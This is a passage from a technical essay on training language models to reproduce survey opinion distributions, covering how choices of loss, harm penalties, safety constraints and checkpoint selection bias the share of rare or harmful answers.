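The last term is largest when the model splits its answers evenly and zero when it always gives the same answer, so minimizing the loss favors less varied answers. The loss is lowest at q = (mp − ½)/(m − 1). If p is below 1/(2m), this value is negative, and the best possible q is zero.

A 3 percent view therefore disappears with 16 generations or fewer. With 30, the best-fitting model expresses it only 1.4 percent of the time. If the loss adds up the squared differences for all four options, the threshold falls to 1/(4m), and the view disappears with eight generations or fewer.

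The researcher can remove this bias by subtracting an estimate of the noise:

corrected distance = (p − q̂)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/(m − 1)

The average of q̂² is q² + q(1 − q)/m, so the average of q̂(1 − q̂) is q(1 − q)(m − 1)/m. Dividing by m − 1 gives q(1 − q)/m, which is the noise term in the average of q̂². The corrected distance is therefore right on average for any m of at least two.

A single corrected distance can be negative. If p is 3 percent, the distance is −0.0011 when one of thirty generations is D and 0.0009 when none is. Rounding negative values up to zero would bring back an upward bias.

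If the human share is also estimated, from n people, the researcher can subtract p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) as well. This doesn't affect training, because the term doesn't involve the model, but it matters for reported scores. The imperfect model in the example gives D 1 percent of the time. With 25 respondents and 30 generations, its uncorrected squared difference on D averages 0.0019, while the true value is 0.0004.

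Applying both corrections to the running totals gives an unbiased estimate of the Cramér distance. Bellemare and colleagues do something similar when they train an image generator. They generate two independent images for each real one and use the difference between the two to measure how much the generator's output varies.

### Which recent methods are exposed

Suh and colleagues avoid both problems in their main experiments by comparing exact token probabilities with fixed survey shares and using KL as the loss.

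Other methods use reinforcement learning, which generates answers and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used GRPO to train a small model to draw answers in proportions stated in the prompt, including countries' answer shares from GlobalOpinionQA. They considered giving every answer in a group of G answers the same reward, based on the total variation distance (TV) between the group and the target. They proved that, for some targets, a model that never gives answers with target shares below 1/G would score better than one that matches the target exactly.

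Their own method rewards each answer by its target share minus its share among the other answers in the group. Leaving out the answer itself is the same correction as above. If an answer counted towards its own share, a model that matched people perfectly would get an average reward of −0.04 for an A and −0.06 for a D in groups of 16. GRPO would then make D rarer because its reward is lower.

Subtracting the group's average reward brings back a small part of the bias. Arabi and colleagues prove that this shifts the best-fitting model by at most 1/(G − 2) in TV, which is 0.016 for their groups of G = 64.

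Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, reach a similar conclusion for training on final answers to problems. They prove that rewards based on squares and other polynomials can be estimated without bias, but the logarithmic rewards that come from KL can't. With a group of K answers, the simple estimate of a logarithmic reward is too low by about (1 − q)/(2Kq), where q is the answer's probability, so the error is largest for rare answers. The best possible estimate reduces the error to order 1/K².

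The method in *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) is the most exposed to this problem. They trained models on tasks that included writing mathematical solutions in a given mix of languages. They used groups of 16 or 32 answers and counted each answer towards its own share. One of their rewards is derived from squared distance, and another, derived from KL divergence, equals the target share divided by the sample share, minus 1.

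The next table shows what GRPO with these rewards would do to answer D if the model could learn any distribution and nothing else affected training.

| Reward | Groups of 16 | Groups of 32 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, leaving out the answer itself | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Squared distance, counting the answer itself | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| KL, counting the answer itself | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |

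KL is safe when only the human answers are a sample, but here it gives the worst result. If D appears once in a group of 32, its sample share is 3.1 percent, slightly above the target, so that answer gets a negative reward. If D doesn't appear, there is no D answer to reward. KL therefore erases any view held by fewer than one person in G.

Kulkarni and colleagues set each category's target share at 20 percent, a third, or zero, so their targets didn't include rare categories. Even so, some runs reduced a requested category to less than 2 percent of the answers. They explain that once all the answers in a group belong to the same category, every answer gets the same reward for matching the target, and subtracting the average reward leaves nothing to bring the missing category back.

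Using only the sign of the difference can cause the opposite error, making rare views too common. Arabi and colleagues tested a reward that indicates whether an answer is too common or too rare, but not by how much. In groups of 64, it keeps reinforcing an answer with a target share of 0.1 percent until the model gives it about 1.1 percent of the time.

Training on exact probabilities avoids all these errors, but it may damage the model in other ways. Arabi and colleagues trained a model with cross-entropy on artificial distributions such as biased coins, and its score fell by 10 points on a general knowledge test and by 23 points on an instruction-following test. With their own reward, the scores changed by less than two points. On the opinion questions and a task about drawing coloured balls, their reward removed 80 to 92 percent of the TV beyond the noise floor, but the general knowledge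 score fell by 2.1 points.

### When W1 is still a good choice

W1 is harmless as a loss if the model's probabilities are exact and each target is fixed and comes from a large sample. Unlike KL, it can then reward a model that "gets it almost right", as Bellemare and colleagues put it. This matters when the model can't match the target exactly.

Suh and colleagues found that training on either loss led to a similar final W1, but W1 would barely change if a rare view disappeared. In the running example, replacing every D with C raises W1 by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. KL was higher after training on W1, which could mean that the model gave some rare answers too seldom, or just that W1 training doesn't minimise KL.

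With small, changing samples of human answers, the Cramér distance is the better choice for an ordered scale. It doesn't push the model to drop rare views, but it barely penalizes a model that does. Replacing every D with C adds only 0.0009 to the loss, the same as moving three percentage points from B to A. KL would be infinite in the first case and about 0.002 in the second. If rare answers matter more than their order, and the model's probabilities are exact, KL is the safer loss.

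## What a harm penalty does with a badly measured tail

Small training samples can make a model drop a rare opinion by accident. A harm penalty makes it drop one on purpose, by adding a cost to the training loss for every answer in the harmful tail:

loss = distance between people and model + λ × model's share of D

The number λ (lambda) sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty doesn't depend on survey data, but the distance does. The distance pulls the model towards the share of D that the survey found, even if the survey measured that share badly.

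Suppose one poll puts D at 3 percent and another puts it at 20, as two polls of young Americans did for Holocaust denial. In the second poll, the other answers in the running example shrink in proportion, so A, B and C get 33, 29 and 18 percent. The developer has only one of the polls. How much a wrong figure matters depends on which distance the loss uses. The calculations below assume that the model can learn any distribution and that its own probabilities are known exactly.

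### KL divergence keeps the relative error

At the lowest loss, moving a little share from one answer to another changes nothing. Raising the model's share qᵢ of an answer lowers the KL divergence by pᵢ/qᵢ per unit, where pᵢ is the measured human share. This ratio must therefore be the same number, μ, for A, B and C. For D, it must also cover the penalty, so it equals μ + λ. The model's share of D is then

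q = h / (μ + λ)

where h is the measured share of D. The shares have to add up to 1, which makes μ the positive solution of μ² + (λ − 1)μ = λ(1 − h). It is slightly below 1 when D is rare, so the penalty divides the measured share by about 1 + λ.

With λ = 4, the model gives D 0.6 percent of the time if the poll measured D at 3 percent, and 4.1 percent of the time if the poll measured it at 20 percent. The penalty reduces D's frequency by about four fifths in both cases, so the second model still gives D almost seven times as often as the first, which is about the ratio between the two poll results.

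With KL, the model's share of D never reaches zero, because the divergence grows without limit as that share approaches zero. Reducing the share to 0.1 percent takes a λ of about 29 with one poll and about 199 with the other.

Chatbot training usually uses KL in the opposite direction, from the model to a reference distribution. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximizing a reward minus this KL is the same as matching a new target distribution. The target is each answer's reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward (divided by the weight on KL), rescaled to add up to 1. A harm penalty is a negative reward for D, so it multiplies the odds of D by e^−λ. With λ = 4, the model gives D 0.06 or 0.46 percent of the time. Both shares are much smaller than without the penalty,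 but the larger is still about eight times the smaller.

In ordinary chatbot training, the reference is the model's own earlier distribution, which the developer can compute exactly. When the reference is a survey, the survey's errors become part of the training target.

### Total variation and Wasserstein distance switch

Moving one point of share from D to another answer raises total variation (TV) by one point and lowers the penalty by λ points. If λ is below 1, this increases their sum, so the model gives D at exactly the polled rate, whether that is 3 or 20 percent. If λ is above 1, moving each point away from D reduces the sum, so the model never gives D.

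The Wasserstein distance (W1) has the same threshold when D is at the end of the scale, because a point moved from D to C travels one step. If the researcher divides W1 by its maximum of 3, the threshold falls to a third.

A developer therefore can't use these distances to halve a rare answer's share. Below the threshold, the penalty has no effect, and the whole measurement error passes into the model. Above it, D's share is zero regardless of the poll result.

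W1 can also produce perverse results when the harmful tail has more than one answer. Suppose the developer penalizes C and D equally. Moving a C answer out of the tail takes one step, to B, but moving a D answer out takes two. With λ = 1.5, the model stops giving the milder answer, C, but gives D as often as before.

### The Cramér distance subtracts a fixed amount

With D at the end of the scale, changing only C and D affects a single gap between running totals, so the loss with the Cramér distance is (q − h)² + λq plus terms that don't involve q. It is lowest at

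q = h − λ/2

or at zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.1, the penalty subtracts five percentage points. The model never gives D if the poll said 3 percent, but gives it 15 percent of the time if the poll said 20. The relative error is now larger than before the penalty, because the smaller share has disappeared and the larger one has lost only a quarter.

Noise near the cutoff also raises the average penalized share. Suppose D's true share is 3 percent in many groups, and the model fits a separate target for each group from 25 respondents. The correct penalized share is zero in all of them. But a group in which two people happened to choose D has a measured share of 8 percent, which leaves 3 percent after the subtraction. Shares in groups with no D answers can't fall below zero to offset this, so the average penalized share is about 0.7 percent.

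| Distance | λ | D's share if measured at 3% | D's share if measured at 20% | Where the removed share goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, people to model | 4 | 0.6% | 4.1% | A, B and C, in proportion |
| KL, model to people | 4 | 0.06% | 0.46% | A, B and C, in proportion |
| TV or W1 | 0.5 | 3% | 20% | Nothing removed |
| TV | 2 | 0% | 0% | Any of A, B and C |
| W1 | 2 | 0% | 0% | C |
| Cramér | 0.1 | 0% | 15% | C |

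(The values of λ aren't comparable between distances, which have different units.)

The last column matters because C is the next most hostile answer. With W1 and λ = 2, neither model ever gives answer D, that the family should not be allowed to move in. But C gets 25 percent with one poll and 38 percent with the other, so a developer who checks only D would miss that most of the error in D has moved to C.

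KL avoids this. If a strong penalty removes nearly all of D, the model gives A, B and C about 41, 36 and 23 percent of the time, whichever poll is used. TV is the same wherever D's share goes, so the result depends on how the training program adjusts the model.

### Setting a ceiling instead of a penalty

A developer can also choose the largest acceptable share of D and let λ follow from it. With KL, the λ that brings a measured share h down to a ceiling c is

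λ = h/c − (1 − h)/(1 − c)

For a ceiling of 1 percent, this is 2.0 if the poll figure was 3 percent and 19.2 if it was 20 percent. The model gives D 1 percent of the time in both cases.

Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, sets a ceiling of this kind for chatbots. It trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. It then maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. It raises λ when average harm is above the limit and lowers λ when average harm is below it.

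Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed but apply the penalty only to harm above the ceiling. They prove that if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε, average harm exceeds the ceiling by at most ε. In the running example, λ = 4 would hold D at the 1 percent ceiling with one poll but leave it at 4.1 percent with the other. λ = 20 would hold D at the ceiling with either poll. Setting λ too high does less damage than it would with an ordinary penalty, because harm below the ceiling isn't penalized.

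Human raters preferred the model's answers in about 60 percent of comparisons. The guarantee covers average harm as measured by the cost model, which matched human safety judgments about 92 percent of the time.

An average can hide large differences between questions. A model could average 1 percent over 20 questions by giving the harmful answer 20 percent of the time on one question and never on the others. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) compares average limits with separate limits for each training example, using Llama 2 7B's refusals of unsafe requests. Average limits made refusals more likely, but the probability of refusal varied widely between requests. With separate limits, the model refused 99.8 percent of the time, and 96.6 percent of its answers were harmless. But its win rate against the original model on ordinary instructions was 45 percent.

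These methods train chatbots to handle harmful requests. No published work seems to have tested a harm penalty on survey opinions. Jo, for example, trains on survey shares with plain cross-entropy, and a developer could add a penalty to that loss.

### Weighting the tail multiplies its noise

Some developers may want a model to be especially accurate about harmful answers, for example to predict how common a prejudice is. One way to do this is to give D's error a larger weight, w, in the loss.

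One possible loss adds up the squared differences between the human and model shares. With 25 respondents and a model that matches people perfectly, sampling noise adds an average of 0.026 to the loss from A, B and C combined, and 0.0012 from D. If the developer multiplies D's term by 100, its noise rises to 0.12, about 80 percent of the loss. The loss then depends mainly on how many of the 25 people happened to choose D. D's weighted term is 0.01 if one person did and 0.25 if two did.

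The weight multiplies real errors in D as well as noise, so it doesn't make D harder to measure. But a model that can't fit every group exactly will lose accuracy on the other answers, A, B and C, by fitting chance differences in D.

With KL or cross-entropy, a weight also changes which model is best. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer in proportion to its weight times its measured share. A weight of 10 on D, meant to make the model more careful about that answer, would make it far more prejudiced. The model would give D 24 percent of the time if the poll measured 3 percent, and 71 percent of the time if the poll measured 20 percent.

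Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, weighted the most harmful answers of a chatbot instead of survey opinions. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate answers from the model in training and from the starting model, and score each answer for harm.
2. Sort the two sets of scores and compare those at the same rank, such as the 90th percentile.
3. Reward the model for being less harmful than the starting model, giving some ranks more weight than others.

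They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters three times with each weighting.

| Training method | Share of safe answers | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Safe RLHF (average harm) | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Equal weight on all ranks | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Weight around a single rank | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Equal weight on the worst ranks only | 0.97 | 0.00 |

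The results varied most when the weight was concentrated around a single rank, as expected if that rank's score is noisy. Spreading the weight over all the worst ranks uses more answers and gave the best result. Three runs are too few to be sure that noise was the reason.

The cost model that guided the training also judged which answers were safe, so the results could favor the models trained on it. In a separate test on harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the version that weighted the worst ranks beat Safe RLHF 29 percent of the time and lost 25 percent. It scored lower than Safe RLHF for helpfulness.

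### Choosing the version with the least measured harm

During training, developers save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, and pick one to release. If they pick the one with the lowest measured harm, its true harm is probably higher than the measurement.

Suppose ten checkpoints each give D 1 percent of the time, and the developer counts D answers in 100 generations from each. Each checkpoint has a 37 percent chance of producing none, so the chance that at least one of the ten produces none is 99 percent. The developer will almost certainly pick a checkpoint with a measured share of zero. With 1,000 generations from each, the lowest measured share averages only about 0.55 percent.

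Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this effect. If the true scores of the candidates have a standard deviation of s and each measurement has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of e, the best candidate's advantage is too large by an average of

κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ depends on the number of candidates. It is 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16. The error is largest when the candidates hardly differ, since the choice then depends almost entirely on luck.

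Hu and Tang tested this on accuracy rather than harm. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep each rewrite that scored better on a small set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

The remedy is to measure the chosen version again on data that wasn't used to choose it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, retesting on 64 new questions removed the average bias from the reported improvement, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Measuring a rare answer takes far more than 64 new generations, but the developer can usually produce that many.

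When new data are scarce, a researcher can split the existing data, choose on one half, then measure on the other. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) did this with prompts for a multilingual toxicity task, averaging over 200 splits and using each half in both roles. Each run produced between 5 and 17 candidate prompts. Measured this way, the best candidate was no better than the prompt the program had already chosen, with a difference of −0.001 in accuracy for the worst group.

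### What to do about an uncertain tail

A model that stands in for survey respondents shouldn't have a harm penalty, because it has to reproduce offensive opinions too. Such models may already show too little prejudice, and a penalty would add to this error. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness moves models' survey answers towards more prosocial options, and that a correction that requires no retraining can bring them back in line with human surveys.

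For a public chatbot, the developer can penalize the estimate of D, base the penalty on an upper confidence limit, or set D's share directly. The next table shows how often the model would give D under each policy, with KL as the distance. The last column covers a group of 25 in which nobody chose D, but the developer uses a pooled estimate of 3 percent based partly on other groups.

| Policy | 3% of 1,000 people | 20% of 1,000 people | None of 25 people, pooled estimate 3% |
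|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize the estimate (λ = 4) | 0.6% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Set λ from the upper limit (ceiling of 1%) | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Fix the share at 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

### Penalizing the estimate

The simplest policy is to treat the measured share as correct and add a harm penalty. This makes prejudice rarer in the model's output without hiding it, and it preserves differences between groups. If one group really holds a view seven times as often as another, the model's output will still show this. With KL divergence, the model's share is nearly proportional to the measured one, so random survey errors roughly average out over many groups.

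The developer can also correct a mistake later. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and harm when the model generates its answers. If a better poll showed that the share was 3 percent instead of 20, a developer using such a method could change the adjustment without retraining the model.

The policy can't separate real differences from false ones. Insincere answers don't average out, so a group with many of them would get a more prejudiced chatbot. λ is also hard to justify to anyone outside the project, since the same value can mean 0.6 percent in one case and 4.1 percent in another.

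### Penalizing an upper limit

A more cautious developer can allow for sampling error by assuming that harm is as high as the data plausibly permit. The best case for this is when the limit applies to the model's own answers, as it does in HC-RLHF, a method that Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. It has two stages:

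1. Train the model to be helpful while keeping an upper limit on its average harm below a threshold. The upper limit is the measured average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The method makes this multiple larger than usual because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data.
2. Calculate a new upper limit on prompts that the training didn't use. If it is above the threshold, return "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

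The chance of returning an unsafe model was supposed to be at most 10 percent. None of 30 trials failed, which is just enough to rule out a failure rate of 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. In another experiment, with only one trial at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest.

The caution didn't make the model less helpful. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 percent of the time and less helpful 30 percent.

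The method needs a different formula for counts of a rare answer because its t-test assumes that the error in the average is bell-shaped. If a model gives no D in 25 generations, the measured average and standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test's upper limit is also zero. The exact limit is 11 percent. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues mention as an alternative, gives 24 percent. The developer can lower the exact limit by generating more answers.

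Applying the same idea to the survey is harder to defend. A developer might set λ so that the model would give D less than 1 percent of the time even if the true share of people choosing D were at its upper limit. In a group of 1,000 where 30 people chose D, the upper limit is about 4 percent and λ is 3.1. In a group of 25 where nobody chose D, the upper limit is 11 percent and λ is 10.4. If a pooled estimate puts D at 3 percent in both groups, the model gives D 0.7 percent of the time for the large group and 0.3 percent for the small one.

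The policy therefore suppresses D most for the group in which nobody expressed it. The developer can't fix this by collecting more data if the survey is over. Losing a clearly hateful answer may be acceptable. But if the harmful tail also includes disputed views, small minorities will lose more of their real opinions than large groups do.

Uncertainty about people's opinions does not make a model more harmful. The model learns from the measured share, and the developer can check how often it gives D. An upper limit on people's share protects against the wrong risk. It also accounts only for sampling error, so it does not correct for the insincere answers behind a figure like 20 percent.

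### Fixing the harmful share

The developer can instead decide how often the model should give D and use the survey only for the other answers. If the chosen share is d, the target for each other answer is

pᵢ × (1 − d) / (1 − h)

With d = 1 percent, the target is 40.8, 35.7, 22.5 and 1 percent. Both polls give the same target because they have the same proportions of A, B and C. The developer can publish d, and others can dispute it without knowing anything about λ.

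This is probably the best policy for a chatbot if nearly everyone agrees that D is harmful. The reason for limiting such an answer doesn't depend on whether 3 or 20 percent of people would give it, so the limit shouldn't depend on that measurement either.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) showed how to do this for free text in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. The developer sets how often a feature should appear, and the method finds the distribution closest to the original model in KL that meets this target. They prove that exactly one such distribution exists. For a single feature, it multiplies the probability of every text with the feature by the same factor and then rescales all the probabilities. Lowering D from 3 to 1 percent takes a factor of about 0.33. A second step trains the model to approximate this distribution.

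They tested the method on a GPT-2 model that wrote biographies.

| Feature of the biographies | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| About business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| About science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| About women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |

The method came closer to its targets when making something rarer than when making something more common, which is encouraging for reducing harmful answers. But it missed every target to some extent, and no target was below 10 percent. A developer who announces a share of 1 percent would still have to measure whether the model meets it.

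The choice of distance still affects how close training gets to the target. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, trained models on targets of this kind with KL in both directions, TV and Jensen-Shannon divergence. In one test, they tried to make GPT-2 write about Muslims as respectfully as it wrote about Christians. The ratio of the two respect scores rose from 0.68 to 0.80, where 1 means equal respect.

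TV did poorly in this test because its training signal stays the same size as the error shrinks, which makes it noisy near the target. KL from the target to the model can also be sensitive to sampling noise, because it gives very large rewards to answers that the model produces too rarely. Go and colleagues recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence as a reasonable default.

The main objection to fixing the share is that the number is arbitrary. A survey can't show whether a chatbot should express a prejudice 1 percent of the time or never. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could define reasonable answers by a minimum level of public support, but acknowledge that such choices can be subjective or arbitrary. A minimum would also bring back the measurement problem. With a 5 percent cutoff, D would count as unreasonable in one poll and reasonable in the other.

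A fixed share also hides real differences between groups and changes over time. If support for D doubled, the model's answers wouldn't show it. Anyone who uses the chatbot to learn what people think would need to know that the developer chose this figure.

Correcting D does not correct the other answers. Suppose the 20 percent figure came from people who picked one of the four answers at random. They would have to make up about three quarters of the sample and would distort A, B and C too. With D set to 1 percent, the target for C would be 30 percent instead of the correct 22.
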